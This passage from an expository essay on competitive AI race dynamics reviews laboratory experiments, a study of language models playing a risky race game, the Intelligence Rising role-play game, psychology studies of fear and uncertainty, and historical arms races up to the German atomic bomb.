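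Losing the race could also protect a player. Suppose that the rival is always unsafe and the maximum is again 90%. A player who starts safe and then copies the rival stays half a step behind and keeps 16.6 points for certain over nine rounds. The rival wins but expects only about 12 points. If the player had matched the rival from the start, they would have tied and earned 6.8 points each on average. Falling slightly behind would not protect a player from a disaster that hit everyone.

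### The rival's last move and the fear of falling behind

After the preregistered tests failed, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns in the data. Such exploratory analyses are more likely to turn up patterns that arose by chance.

People tended to choose unsafe after their rival had done so, which is the clearest pattern in the results. In the fullest regression, the coefficient for the rival's last move is 0.607 (p = 0.002). For a player who has just chosen safe, the odds of choosing unsafe next are about 1.8 times as high if the rival has just chosen unsafe rather than safe. This would raise a 50% chance of choosing unsafe to about 65%.

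The pattern is weaker in the kind of regression the researchers preregistered, which gives each pair its own baseline (coefficient 0.282, p = 0.057). Two habitually reckless players will often make unsafe choices one after the other without copying each other, and the baselines remove these coincidences. But they may also remove some real copying, because players who copy each other become pairs that are reckless or careful throughout.

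The evidence on falling behind, which gave the paper its title, is more fragile. After a round in which both players chose safe, a player's odds of choosing unsafe are about a quarter lower for each step of lead (coefficient −0.296, p = 0.048). If the regression leaves out what the player did in the first round, the coefficient shrinks to −0.238 and is no longer significant (p = 0.113). For a player who has just chosen unsafe against a safe rival, the estimates add up to +0.17, so leaders were slightly more likely to choose unsafe again. A simpler regression, which assumes that a lead has the same effect whatever the two players did in the previous round, also gives a positive coefficient, but it is not significant.

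The effect of position is hard to isolate, partly because position depends on earlier choices. A player can lead only by having chosen unsafe more often than the rival, so leaders tend to be people who like choosing unsafe. This could hide a tendency to take risks among players who are behind.

Fernández Domingos and Han suggest that fear of falling behind leads people to take risks, but a calm player who understood the rules would have shown the same tendency. An unsafe choice always earned 1.4 points more in the round than a safe one, and only a player who won or tied could suffer a setback, so someone too far behind to catch up could choose unsafe without risk.

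Every participant also had a rival, so the experiment can't show how much of the unsafe play was due to competition. Measuring that would have required a comparison group who developed the technology alone, with the same speeds and risks. The researchers didn't vary what the players knew about each other either, so they didn't run the test proposed in the first section, which would remove players' doubt about their rivals to see whether they stop racing.

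### Patent races and contests

Economists have run experiments on races for longer, mostly on races that involve no danger. In *Racing with uncertainty*, Zizzo (2002) tested Harris and Vickers's model, in which the leader tries harder than the follower and both try harder as the gap closes. His subjects mostly didn't behave that way. Leaders invested no more than followers who were fairly close behind, and the race didn't become something like a monopoly as the gap widened. Players who were level did invest more near the finish, as the model predicts, but players in general invested more the further they had got, which the model doesn't explain.

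A later experiment, *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity* (Kassab and Xie, 2025), produced results closer to the theory. It paired players at random and varied whether they started level or one had a head start. Players tried hardest when level, less when leading and least when behind. They also wasted more money in races that started level than in races with a head start. Their behaviour moved closer to the equilibrium in the second half of each session, after practice that competitors in a one-time race would not get.

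Followers gave up in this experiment, while in the AI race some may have taken more risks. The two results are compatible because a follower who invests less in a patent race saves money, whereas choosing safe in the AI race was slower and also paid less in every round. Stafford and colleagues' model similarly distinguishes a laggard that waits from one that gambles on a primitive version of the technology.

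In simpler contests, people often compete harder than theory predicts. In a typical experiment, two players buy lottery tickets for a prize of 100, and each player's chance of winning equals their share of the tickets. If the players spend *x* and *y*, the first player's expected profit is 100*x*/(*x* + *y*) − *x*. In equilibrium, where neither player can do better by changing only their own spending, each spends 25, so together they spend half the value of the prize. A 2015 survey of such experiments by Emmanuel Dechenaux, Dan Kovenock and Roman Sheremeta found that subjects commonly spend well above the equilibrium amount.

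They discuss several possible causes. People may enjoy winning for its own sake, and some subjects will spend money to win a prize worth nothing. They may care about earning more than their opponent instead of earning as much as possible. They may also misjudge the probabilities or make mistakes. In a technology race, mistakes should become rarer with experience, but a taste for winning would make racers hurry more than the money at stake justifies, even if they understood the game perfectly. The models of dangerous races in the earlier sections include no such taste, except where a modeller counts it as part of enmity, so they could underestimate how fast people would go.

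Overspending in a contest is wasteful but safe, so it is only indirect evidence about people's willingness to take risks. Other experiments provide more direct evidence. In their review of earlier work, Fernández Domingos and Han report that people in tournaments often take greater risks when they otherwise have little chance of winning, or when the winner takes most of the rewards. The effect varies with the rules of the contest and with how players did in earlier contests.

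### Language models as players

Having large language models, the systems behind chatbots, play the same game is much cheaper than having people play it. In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had seven models each play against a copy of itself. The paper compares the models with people using data from Fernández Domingos and Han, who are also co-authors.

Over the first five rounds, people chose the unsafe option 56% of the time. Among the models, the rate ranged from 17% for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano to 83% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5 were among the more cautious, at 22% and 33%. Only GPT-5.4-nano, at 54%, was close to the human average.

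The models also reacted differently to the maximum risk. These are the shares of unsafe choices for people (from the second round on) and for the five models with published rates at each level:

| Player | 10% maximum | 60% maximum | 90% maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100.0% | 80.1% | 69.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100.0% | 72.3% | 53.9% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 83.8% | 70.8% | 62.6% |
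| People | 64.0% | 55.8% | 56.4% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 57.7% | 49.6% | 56.7% |
| GPT-5-nano | 12.3% | 15.1% | 14.5% |

Claude Opus 5 responded most sharply to risk, almost always choosing the unsafe option when risk was lowest and almost never when it was highest. This resembles the evolutionary model of the race, which at its main settings predicts about 99% unsafe play when the maximum risk is 10%, 98% at 60% and 2% at 90%. People were much less sensitive to risk than either Claude Opus 5 or the model.

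Players can reach the same average through different sequences of moves. Pham and colleagues sorted these sequences by similarity and found eleven common patterns. People produced all eleven, while 95% of GPT-5-nano's sequences fell into just three and all of Claude Opus 5's fell into two. GPT-5.4-nano matched the human average, but about half of its sequences fitted none of the patterns. A researcher who replaced people with copies of one model would lose most of this variety. The loss matters in a race because the danger may depend on the most reckless player, as in Polborn's model, and an average doesn't show how reckless that player is.

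The models' behaviour also depended heavily on wording. Pham and colleagues described the company's executive to some models at one of six levels, from very cautious to very willing to take risks. Moving from the lowest level to the highest raised unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Among people, willingness to gamble, as measured by a lottery choice, made almost no difference. The two results aren't really comparable, because the description works as an instruction to the model, while the lottery choice measures a person's attitude to risk before the race begins.

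Another problem is that a model can pick a valid move without keeping track of the game. Pham and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model that wasn't among the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but updated the state of the race correctly only 22% of the time and calculated expected payoffs correctly only 17% of the time. When the researchers replaced the words "safe" and "unsafe" with the letters P and Q, the model's choices changed with the story around the game if P meant safe, but not if Q did, even though the rules were identical in both cases. Nobody has published the same tests for the seven models in the main comparison, so it isn't clear whether they were weighing risks or reacting to the wording.

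Language models make it easy to try variations that would be expensive to run with people. Formal models give conflicting results on how the number of players affects safety, so Pham and colleagues ran races with three, four and five players. GPT-5-nano chose the unsafe option 16%, 27% and 22% of the time, respectively, and GPT-5.4-nano stayed between 84% and 87%. Neither rate rose or fell steadily as players were added. The payoffs in each round also changed with the number of players, so even a clear trend would have been hard to interpret. Results like these can suggest experiments to run with people, but they are evidence about how particular models behave under particular instructions.

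### Role-play exercises

In the experiments so far, players could only pick a speed or an amount to spend. Role-play exercises also let players negotiate, spy on a rival or start a war, but they give researchers much less control. The best-documented one about AI is Intelligence Rising, in which teams play governments and technology companies over several imagined years. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes what the game's facilitators saw in 43 games between September 2020 and July 2024.

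A game usually had 8 to 12 players in four teams, two representing states such as the United States and China and two representing companies such as Microsoft and Baidu. On each turn, every team divided its research effort among possible advances in AI and chose up to two other actions, which could be almost anything. Teams could keep their moves secret. They all committed to their moves before learning what the others had done, and a facilitator then decided what happened. The research led towards a transformative AI system. If a team built one, a dice roll usually helped decide whether it was safe.

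The game's facilitators report that companies nearly always raced when all research was public. The companies spent their turns hiring talent from each other and trying to be first to the next advance. They stressed safety when talking to governments but often gave it a low priority in their own plans. In Gan's model, by contrast, companies slow down if they publish everything at once, because none of them can get ahead. The results may differ because companies in the game could still gain from being first to use what everyone knew.

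Several teams often reached the most advanced AI together on the final turn. Each of these teams then rolled separately for safety, and a single failure spoiled the ending for everyone. This is closer to Polborn's assumption that rival products coexist than to Armstrong and colleagues' assumption of a single winner.

Companies tended to side with their own governments, and the losing bloc often used military force to stop the other from deploying its system. The security dilemma predicts this response if defeat looks permanent. Spying was widespread, and teams frequently stole their rivals' trained models. Some signed a treaty to limit research and then continued it in secret. When states negotiated only at the end, under time pressure, they usually failed to agree on terms, and any agreement they did reach often broke down within minutes. The best results came when teams recognised the danger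 early, built trust and agreed on strict verification.

The more the designers built these patterns into the game, the less we can learn from them about real races. The three facilitators helped design the game, ran it, judged the players' actions and wrote the paper with a fourth author, who led the sessions in which they pooled their impressions. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge that the facilitators pushed the story in particular directions, both explicitly and implicitly. They designed the game so that companies would outrun governments unless the governments acted early, which partly explains why governments often reacted too late. One purpose of the game was to make players aware of catastrophic risks from AI.

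Facilitators also filled in a report form for only 17 of the 43 games, and the paper describes most patterns with words such as "often" and "generally" instead of counts. The designers didn't run matched games with and without features such as reliable inspection, so nobody can tell whether verification produced the good endings or cooperative groups were more likely to agree to it.

The players weren't representative of decision-makers either. They mostly came through word of mouth from circles already interested in AI and its risks, and at least 39 of the games included people who worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so. Such players know the subject, which makes their moves more realistic, but they have also read the same arguments about races as the designers and may act out what they expect a race to look like. The facilitators noticed that even American players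 found it hard to switch between playing presidents of different parties.

A simpler possible explanation for the broken agreements at the end of the games is that players who know a session is about to finish have little to lose by breaking a promise, because nobody will have time to punish them. Fernández Domingos and Han's players never knew which round would be their last. Unless a government expects the technology to end the contest, it usually has more to lose by breaking a treaty, because it has to deal with its rivals afterwards.

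## Psychology experiments on fear, groups and uncertainty

The AI race experiment couldn't show whether players chose the unsafe option out of fear, greed or calculation. Psychologists and economists have separated these motives in simpler games. They have also compared individuals with groups, which matters because firms and governments usually decide as groups.

### Why groups compete more than individuals

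In a typical experiment, two people play a prisoner's dilemma for small amounts of money. Two groups of three also play it for the same payoffs per person, and the members of each group talk before they choose. The groups usually compete more, which psychologists call the interindividual-intergroup discontinuity effect. *Beyond the Group Mind* (Wildschut, Pinter and colleagues, 2003) combined 130 such comparisons and found that groups are generally more competitive, though the size of the difference varies with the setting.

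Either fear or greed could produce the effect, because both lead players to make the same choice in a prisoner's dilemma. In 1990 Chester Insko, John Schopler and colleagues separated the two motives by adding an option to withdraw, which guarantees a middling payoff. Suppose withdrawal is worth 2 in the prisoner's dilemma of the first section. A player who is fairly sure the rival will race should withdraw, because racing would bring only about 1. A player who races anyway is probably hoping for the 4 that racing brings against a restrained rival.

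Researchers can also control the opponent's strategy. If the opponent always cooperates, players have nothing to fear, so those who still compete are probably greedy. If the opponent copies each player's last move, a greedy player no longer gains by competing. Wildschut and colleagues found a larger gap in competitiveness between groups and individuals when the opponent always cooperated than when it reciprocated. Groups are apparently more willing than individuals to exploit a harmless opponent, so reassuring them may not be enough to stop them competing. The gap was also larger when group members had to reach a joint decision, when participants could talk freely and when their interests conflicted severely.

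Belonging to a group may make people greedier. Mifune, Hizen and colleagues (2016), in *Preemptive Striking in Individual and Group Conflict*, review earlier work suggesting that people in groups feel more anonymous, support each other's self-interest and follow a norm of favouring their own side. Greed should therefore depend on the size of a player's own side, and fear on the size of the opposing side. Earlier researchers tested this by having individuals play against groups of three. In the prisoner's dilemma, competition was highest between two groups, lowest between two individuals and intermediate when an individual faced a group, which suggests that both greed and fear contribute to competition.

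### Attacking out of fear

Simunovic, Mifune and Yamagishi (2013) designed the game in *Preemptive strike* to isolate fear, so nobody can earn more by attacking a peaceful opponent. *Intergroup Biases in Fear-induced Aggression* (2017) describes the payoffs. Two players each start with 1,500 yen and can press a button within 60 seconds. If neither does, both keep their money. The first to press it loses 100 yen, and the other player loses 1,000 yen and can no longer attack.

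Almost half of the players attacked. When only one of the two players had a working button, and so had nothing to fear, only one in 26 attacked. An attacker ends up far ahead of the victim in both versions, so spite could have motivated attacks in either, but it evidently motivated very few people. *Intergroup Biases in Fear-induced Aggression* also cites experiments in which people could help their own group with or without harming another group. Most chose to help without doing harm.

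The game is a form of stag hunt, so the threshold formula from the first section applies. Attacking a peaceful opponent costs 100 yen. If the opponent is going to attack, a player who waits gets 500 yen, while a player who also attacks has an even chance of 1,400 or 500, an average of 950. An attack therefore pays if the chance of being attacked is above 100/550, or 18%. The table gives the same calculation for three later versions of the game, described below:

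| Version | Neither attacks | First attacker | Victim | Attacking pays above | Share who attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | ¥1,500 | ¥1,400 | ¥500 | 18% | almost 50% |
| Lower stakes, 2017 | ¥1,000 | ¥900 | ¥500 | 33% | 19% |
| Individuals, 2016 | ¥500 | ¥400 | ¥100 | 40% | 42% |
| American version, 2017 | $3.00 | $2.50 | $0.50 | 33% | 50% |

In the original experiment, a player who expected half of the others to attack was right to attack first, because attacking would have earned 1,175 yen on average and waiting 1,000. Players rarely attacked when they felt safe, but they were right to suspect that others might attack, because those others suspected them too. In the lower-stakes version, so few people attacked that waiting paid better.

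The share of attackers doesn't follow the payoffs closely. Two versions with a threshold of 33% produced attack rates of 19% and 50%. In a second experiment with the original payoffs, Simunovic and colleagues divided people into artificial groups, and the rate was only about 30%. It barely depended on whether the opponent was in the player's own group. *Intergroup Biases in Fear-induced Aggression* repeated this comparison with 176 students, grouped by their taste in paintings, and found identical rates for both kinds of opponent. Men attacked more often than women (30% against 5%). Every player in the lower-stakes version could be attacked, so it couldn't repeat the test that removed fear.

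Mifune and colleagues expected groups to provoke more fear than individuals in the strike game. Each group of three had five minutes to discuss its decision, and each person had the same amount at stake. The test statistics in their paper imply these attack rates, with 50 players or groups in each cell:

| | Against an individual | Against a group |
|---|---|---|
| **An individual attacks** | 42% | 34% |
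| **A group attacks** | 72% | 44% |

Individuals were no more likely to attack a group than to attack another individual, and two groups were no more aggressive than two individuals. Unlike the prisoner's dilemma, the strike game doesn't reward greed, so the discontinuity effect may depend on that incentive.

Mifune and colleagues didn't predict that groups would attack individuals so often. They suggest that the groups may have expected a lone opponent to panic and strike. If so, the groups were wrong. Two thirds of the individuals waited, and the groups would have earned more by waiting too, since attacking earned more only when the chance of being attacked was above 40%. The individuals made the opposite mistake by waiting when they faced a 72% chance of attack.

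When real groups face a threat that they can remove, the results are closer to the original experiment. Böhm, Rusch and Gürerk (2016), in *What Makes People Go to War?*, varied whether groups were attacking or defending in a conflict. The wish to protect their own group led people both to retaliate and to strike first. When the other group posed no threat, the researchers observed what they call "full peace".

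The evidence that fear as an emotion causes attacks is weaker. *The Value of Hope* (Chipman, 2017) describes experiments in which the psychologist Nir Halevy induced different emotions in people playing the American version of the game. Hopeful players attacked 31% of the time, compared with 49% for fearful players, 51% for happy players and 50% for a control group. Halevy concluded that a lack of hope predicts attacks better than fear does.

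This doesn't contradict the result of the one-sided game, because "fear" has two meanings here. Simunovic and colleagues removed the possibility of being attacked. Halevy had players recall an emotional experience, which didn't change what the opponent could do. When he raised the risk of attack itself in other experiments, players attacked more. Expecting an attack gives even a calm player a reason to strike first, which nervousness alone does not.

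### Arms races in the laboratory

In the strike game, players are already armed. *Arms Races and Conflict* (Abbink, Dong and Huang, 2019; published in *The Economic Journal* in 2021) added the decision to acquire weapons. Pairs of Australian students played for 13 rounds. In each of the first 12, a player earned between A$1.70 and A$3.40 from a lottery and could spend A$1 on a "token", which the researchers call a rocket. A player could also spend A$1.50 to strike. If the player with more rockets struck, the other lost all past earnings and 90% of future ones. If both had the same number, a strike ruined them both.

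Nobody could gain money from a victim, and both rockets and strikes were expensive. Two players who cared only about money, and who each knew that the other did too, would therefore never arm or strike. The researchers compared four versions:

| Version | Pairs | Average spending on rockets per player | Pairs in which someone struck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both start unarmed and see each other's rockets | 29 | A$7.22 | 45% |
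| Both start unarmed and rockets are hidden | 29 | A$7.60 | 10% |
| One starts half a rocket ahead | 30 | A$2.43 | 70% |
| One starts half a rocket ahead and the two can trade | 26 | A$3.27 | 27% |

In the first two versions, 82% of the players who bought rockets wrote that they wanted insurance or security against a strike, and fewer than 5% wrote that they wanted to strike. People may disguise aggressive motives in a questionnaire, but the purchases fit these answers, since players spent about as much when their rockets were hidden and couldn't frighten anyone. Unlike the original strike game, the experiment had no version in which a player was completely safe, so it doesn't measure how much players would arm without fear.

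The main danger was one player getting ahead of the other. When rockets were visible, both players in 12 of the 29 pairs bought one every round, so neither got ahead. In the other 17 pairs, one player did get ahead, and 13 of these pairs ended in a strike, nine of them as soon as the gap opened. Strikes were even more common when the gap was permanent, although this difference was borderline significant (p = 0.050). A leader who strikes no longer has to fear being overtaken or keep paying for rockets.

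Hiding the rockets made strikes rare but did not reduce the arms race. A player who struck without knowing the rival's strength risked ruining both of them or only himself. A gap also opened in 16 of the pairs with hidden rockets, and none of these ended in a strike. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, ignorance about a rival's capability also makes racers more careful.

In the version with trade, the players could agree each round on how to split A$7, which was always more than their two lotteries paid together. A strike ended this income. They nearly always agreed on an equal split, and the share of pairs with a strike fell from 70% to 27%. The working paper concludes that trade also reduces arms races, but players who could trade spent no less on rockets than those who couldn't. Bargaining also put the players in contact for up to a minute each round, so some of the drop in strikes may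 come from contact instead of the money.

A leader that expects to lose its lead has a similar reason to act early. Abbink, Dong and Huang (2022) had a rising power make offers to a declining one in two stages, with the rising power more likely to win a war in the second. The declining power chose whether to accept or fight. It fought less often when the shift in power was small or when the rising power could commit itself to a later offer. Communication and repeated play also made fighting less likely. A technology race may lack the first two conditions, because the shift could be very large and a future winner can't easily bind itself to share.

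### When nobody knows where the danger begins

Other researchers studied groups that face not an opponent but a common danger or limit, and don't know exactly where it lies. In 1990 David Budescu, Amnon Rapoport and Ramzi Suleiman reported experiments in which each player asked for some amount from a shared pool. If the requests together exceeded the pool, nobody got anything. Players asked for more when the range of possible pool sizes was wider, even though the average size stayed the same.

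Greater uncertainty can make a purely calculating player ask for more too. Suppose five players share a pool that they know holds 500 points. They can each ask for 100, and nobody would gain by asking for more. Now suppose that every size from 0 to 1,000 is equally likely. Each extra point requested lowers everyone's chance of success by a tenth of a percentage point, but the player who asks for it counts only his own loss. In equilibrium each player asks for about 167, and they get nothing five times out of six. Their combined expected payoff would be highest if they asked for 500 in total, which would succeed half the time.

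*Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012) later tested this reasoning for a catastrophe, using 400 German students in groups of ten. Each student could buy up to 10 chips at €0.10 and another 10 at €1 to contribute to the group. Every chip contributed paid each member €0.05, but if the group's total fell short of a threshold, every member lost money. The students could first propose a target and pledge a contribution, though neither was binding. The instructions never mentioned the climate, and neither the threshold nor the loss depended on guesses about it.

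In the basic version, the threshold was 150 chips and the loss €15. In other versions, a spinning wheel chose the loss, between €10 and €20, or the threshold, between 100 and 200 chips, or both. Each version had ten groups:

| Uncertain | Average group contribution | Groups that avoided the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 151 | 8 |
| Size of the loss | 156 | 10 |
| Threshold | 77 | 0 |
| Both | 80 | 0 |

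With a known threshold, each student's fair share was 15 chips, which cost €6. If the others were going to contribute their shares, a student who held back even one chip would save €1 and lose €15 on average, whether or not everyone knew the exact loss. The students were in a stag hunt, so a promise that others would contribute was enough to make contributing worthwhile.

When the threshold could be anywhere between 100 and 200, each additional chip in that range reduced the chance of catastrophe by only one percentage point. This was worth €0.15 to the student who bought it, plus the €0.05 that every chip paid. An expensive chip cost €1, so a student who bought one could expect to lose money, although the chip was worth €2 to the group as a whole. The uncertain threshold turned a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma. Each student would still have been €14 better off if everyone had bought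 every chip than if nobody had bought any.

Almost all students kept their pledges when the threshold was known. When only the threshold was uncertain, they pledged slightly more, an average of 15.8 chips each, but 82% of them contributed less than they had pledged. In a questionnaire, students said they had used their proposals to encourage others. As in the AI race experiment, a person's general attitude to risk had no detectable effect on behaviour.

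Uncertainty about the size of a catastrophe could still be harmful in other settings. In this experiment, even the smallest possible loss, €10, was more than the cost of the fair share. In a technology race, the smallest possible loss might be zero, and some racers may expect to lose nothing.

Barrett and Dannenberg's next experiment narrowed the range of possible thresholds. In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (2014), they kept the average threshold at 150 and the loss at €15. If the possible thresholds cover a range of *R* chips, one more chip is worth €15/*R* + €0.05 to its buyer. This equals the €1 price when *R* is 15.8, so cooperation should be stable below that width and collapse above it:

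| Possible thresholds | Value of one more chip to its buyer | Groups, out of ten, certain to avoid the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | €15.05 for the decisive chip | 8 |
| 145 to 155 | €1.55 | 4 |
| 140 to 160 | €0.80 | 0 |
| 135 to 165 | €0.55 | 0 |
| 100 to 200 | €0.20 | 0 |

The other six groups in the second row still had at least a 30% chance of avoiding the loss. In the third row every group failed, although the range was only ten chips wider. A modest improvement in knowledge can therefore change behaviour completely if it crosses the dividing line. A larger improvement that doesn't cross it may have no effect.

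Cooperation can withstand more uncertainty when the potential loss is larger. With a threshold anywhere from 100 to 200, a loss of at least €95 would in theory have made full cooperation stable. People who expect an AI disaster to be enormous could therefore cooperate even if they are very uncertain about where it begins. Roussel and colleagues' model implies the same. But nobody has tested such losses in a laboratory, and the racers would all have to agree that the loss is that large.

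The students in these experiments knew that every threshold in the range was equally likely, so they faced only what Knight called risk. Dannenberg, Löschel and colleagues (2015) also tested deep uncertainty. In their experiment, also reported in the earlier working paper *Coordination under threshold uncertainty in a public goods game*, all groups succeeded when they knew the threshold. Uncertainty about the threshold generally made success less likely, especially when the groups didn't know the probabilities either. Groups did better if their members showed early that they were willing to contribute and share the burden fairly. People contributed less when the odds were unknown, perhaps because a player who doesn't know the odds also finds it harder to guess what the others will do. If they had behaved like Ellsberg's respondents, they might instead have planned for a high threshold and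 contributed more.

*Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* reports that groups facing an uncertain threshold still cooperate more than groups facing no threshold. Vague warnings of a disaster may therefore slow people down somewhat, but not enough to prevent it.

A race differs from these games in two ways, one that discourages caution and one that encourages it. The students had no prize for contributing the least, whereas a developer that skips precautions may win the race. But one chip hardly changed the total, while one reckless developer might cause a disaster alone. A developer's caution could therefore greatly affect its own survival, which gives it a better reason to be careful than the students had to contribute.

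### Uncertainty about harm to others

Uncertainty can also make people more considerate, according to *Uncertainty about the impact of social decisions increases prosocial behaviour* (Andreas Kappes and colleagues, 2018). People behaved more selfishly when they didn't know whether a choice would have a bad outcome, but less selfishly when they didn't know how much a bad outcome would hurt someone else. This reduction in selfishness appeared both in choices about real money and in imagined choices about infectious disease.

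For example, a person with a cough may go to work if she thinks she probably isn't infectious. If she knows she is infectious but doesn't know whether her colleague is healthy or frail, she may stay at home. Doubt about infection gives her an excuse to go, while doubt about her colleague's health makes her think of the worst case.

The threshold experiments partly fit this distinction. Students who didn't know the threshold also didn't know whether one more chip would prevent the catastrophe, and they contributed less. Uncertainty about the loss didn't significantly raise contributions, but nearly everyone already contributed a full share when the loss was known, so there was little room for an increase. The causes may also differ. Kappes and colleagues studied concern for other people, whereas the loss in Barrett and Dannenberg's game fell on the players themselves, and the incentives alone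 explain most of what they did.

A developer in a technology race may have both kinds of doubt, not knowing whether skipping a test will cause an accident or how many people an accident would hurt. On this evidence, arguing about the chance of an accident could encourage haste, while drawing attention to the possible victims could encourage care. But the people in Kappes and colleagues' experiments had no rival. They gave up some money or convenience by being considerate, whereas a developer might expect that if it is careful, a less careful competitor will win and put the same people at risk.

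### From students to firms and states

The direct evidence that removing fear stops attacks in the strike game comes from 26 people. The finding is probably sound, because the difference from the two-sided version is so large that it is unlikely to be chance, and Böhm and colleagues found something similar with groups in a different game. The share of people who attack is much less certain, because it ranged from 19% to 50% among individuals playing variants of the same game.

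The threshold result has appeared in several experiments, but Barrett and Dannenberg's two papers overlap. The 2014 results for the known threshold and for the range from 100 to 200 match the 2012 results in every published detail, including the share of students who kept their pledges. They almost certainly come from the same 20 groups, so only the three intermediate ranges are new evidence. Each version had ten groups, too few for the difference between four successes and none to show exactly where the dividing line is.

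Nearly all the players were students, at universities in countries including Japan, Germany and Australia, and they played for between a few dollars and a few dozen dollars. It isn't clear whether such small stakes make students strike too rarely or too often. Losing 1,000 yen is much less frightening than losing a war, so they may have less reason to strike first. But they can also strike without killing anyone or starting a war they might lose. In the strike game, attacking a peaceful opponent costs the attacker only 100 yen. If a mistaken attack did as much harm as one between nuclear powers, the threshold for attacking would be far higher.

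Halevy cautions that his results probably apply better to everyday relationships than to governments and armies, whose procedures may override a passing emotion. Abbink and colleagues (2019) note that leaders with expert advisers might act more peacefully, as theory predicts, but add that even a small doubt about the other side's rationality could undo this. The experiments with groups provide little evidence that discussion alone makes people calmer. Groups competed more than individuals in the prisoner's dilemma, and 44% of groups attacked another group even after five minutes of deliberation. Those groups, however, consisted of three strangers who would never meet their opponents again. A government has specialists who can question a bad estimate of a rival, but it may also have departments that gain budgets and influence from the race.

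## Weapons races in the historical record

Unlike players in a laboratory, governments that raced for weapons thought they were risking their countries. Their archives record what ministers, officers and scientists believed about their rivals at the time. For each of five cases, this section compares those beliefs and the evidence for them with what each side decided and what later turned out to be true.

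### The naval scare of 1909

Britain had long expected Germany to have 13 dreadnoughts, the newest and most powerful battleships, by the spring of 1912. In early 1909 the Admiralty, which ran the British navy, raised its forecast to 17 and thought 21 were possible. Britain expected to have 18 itself. In the spring of 1912 Germany had ten, according to Seligmann in *Intelligence Information and the 1909 Naval Scare*.

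Seligmann went through the British Admiralty's secret reports on German shipbuilding and found them numerous and largely correct. Many historians had assumed that the Admiralty relied on gossip, or exaggerated the German threat to get a bigger budget. In October 1908 a Berlin newspaper wrote that the German navy had already assigned two battleships that it was not due to order until April 1909, and the British naval attaché confirmed the story. Trevor Dawson, a former naval officer at the arms firm Vickers, went to the Schichau shipyard in Danzig to check. The yard refused to let him in, so he walked out onto the ice in front of it and saw work under way on the keel of a large battleship. He also reported that Krupp, which made Germany's heavy naval guns, was buying 1,020 tons of nickel for the second half of 1909, about as much as the main British arms firms together used in a year.

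At the end of March 1909, Admiral Tirpitz, the German navy minister, admitted he had promised two contracts early. He said he had wanted a better price and that Schichau had started work to avoid dismissing its workers. A departing British attaché later claimed to have told the Admiralty much the same in August 1908.

The Admiralty wrongly inferred that ships begun early would be ready early. Its director of intelligence thought Germany could finish them in little more than two years, but German yards needed 36 to 40 months, and neither ship entered service ahead of time. British visitors had seen the excellent shipyards and gun factories but seem to have known little about the German navy's slow procurement or the late deliveries of armour plate.

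Britain ordered eight dreadnoughts in 1909, up from two the year before. Winston Churchill, who had opposed the increase, joked that the Admiralty had asked for six, the economisers had offered four, and they had compromised on eight (International Churchill Society, 2017). The navy's budget rose by about a quarter in two years, to £40.6 million (Hansard, 1910).

Four of the eight ships were supposed to depend on whether Germany might have 17. A member of Parliament pointed out in Hansard (1911) that the navy minister, Reginald McKenna, had amended his forecast on 29 March 1909, yet the government decided that July to build all eight. McKenna replied that a full answer would be too long for question time. By July 1909 the government was also citing new battleships planned by Austria and Italy.

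### The German atomic bomb

In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter, written largely by the physicist Leo Szilard, warning President Roosevelt that uranium might make extremely powerful bombs possible. The letter mentioned that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czech mines it had taken over. Szilard and other European physicists had good reason to worry, because German scientists had been the first to split uranium and some of the world's best physicists had stayed in Germany. According to the Nuclear Museum, many thought Germany might be two years ahead.

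The Americans had almost no evidence from inside Germany. By default, they assumed that the best German scientists were working on an atomic bomb with the full support of German industry. American secrecy made this assumption hard to check. According to the museum, military intelligence officers were not allowed to know anything about atomic energy, so they could not have analysed German progress.

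The Germans themselves had concluded before 1943 began that an attempt to build a bomb would probably fail. The Nuclear Museum's *The Race for the Bomb* explains that they continued their research but never turned it into an industrial programme. About a hundred scientists took part, according to The New York Review of Books, while the Manhattan Project employed more than 100,000 people. The fear of a German bomb still had some basis. Walker, in *Heisenberg, Goudsmit and the German Atomic Bomb*, argues that the German effort was a weapons programme and that its scientists knew what they were doing.

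The Allies learned the state of Germany's nuclear program through Alsos, a mission of scientists and intelligence officers who followed the invading armies. In November 1944 its scientific leader, Samuel Goudsmit, concluded from papers captured in Strasbourg that Germany had no bomb and would not have one soon. The historian Alex Wellerstein writes on his Nuclear Secrecy Blog that the mission was certain by the spring of 1945.

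This is close to the test proposed in the first section, in which racers lose their doubt about a rival and either stop or carry on. One scientist who stopped was Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who had come to Los Alamos with the British team. He had joined the project because he thought that only an Allied bomb could deter Hitler from using a German one. Rotblat (1985), in *Leaving the bomb project*, recalls that he never meant anyone to use the Allied bomb. He had doubted for some time that Germany could succeed but, as he says in *Joseph Rotblat*, he "could not be sure that the Germans would not find a shortcut". When he learned in late 1944 that the Germans had given up, he resigned, and he left before Christmas. Security officers suspected him of spying and forbade him to tell his colleagues why he was going, according to Pugwash History's *Rotblat* (2009).

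No other scientist is known to have left on moral grounds. Rotblat thought many stayed out of scientific curiosity and wanted to see the test before debating how to use the bomb. Others, he thought, stayed because they hoped it would shorten the war with Japan or because they feared for their careers. He believed most had no moral qualms. Some of his colleagues may not have known what Alsos had found, but after Germany surrendered in May 1945, they all knew they were no longer racing Germany. The work continued, and the first test took place in July.

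Fear of Germany was enough to start the Manhattan Project, but the project could continue without it. By 1944 the United States also had a war with Japan to win, and the scientists were close to solving a problem they had spent years on. The project's continuation does not mean the original fear was insincere.

### The hydrogen bomb

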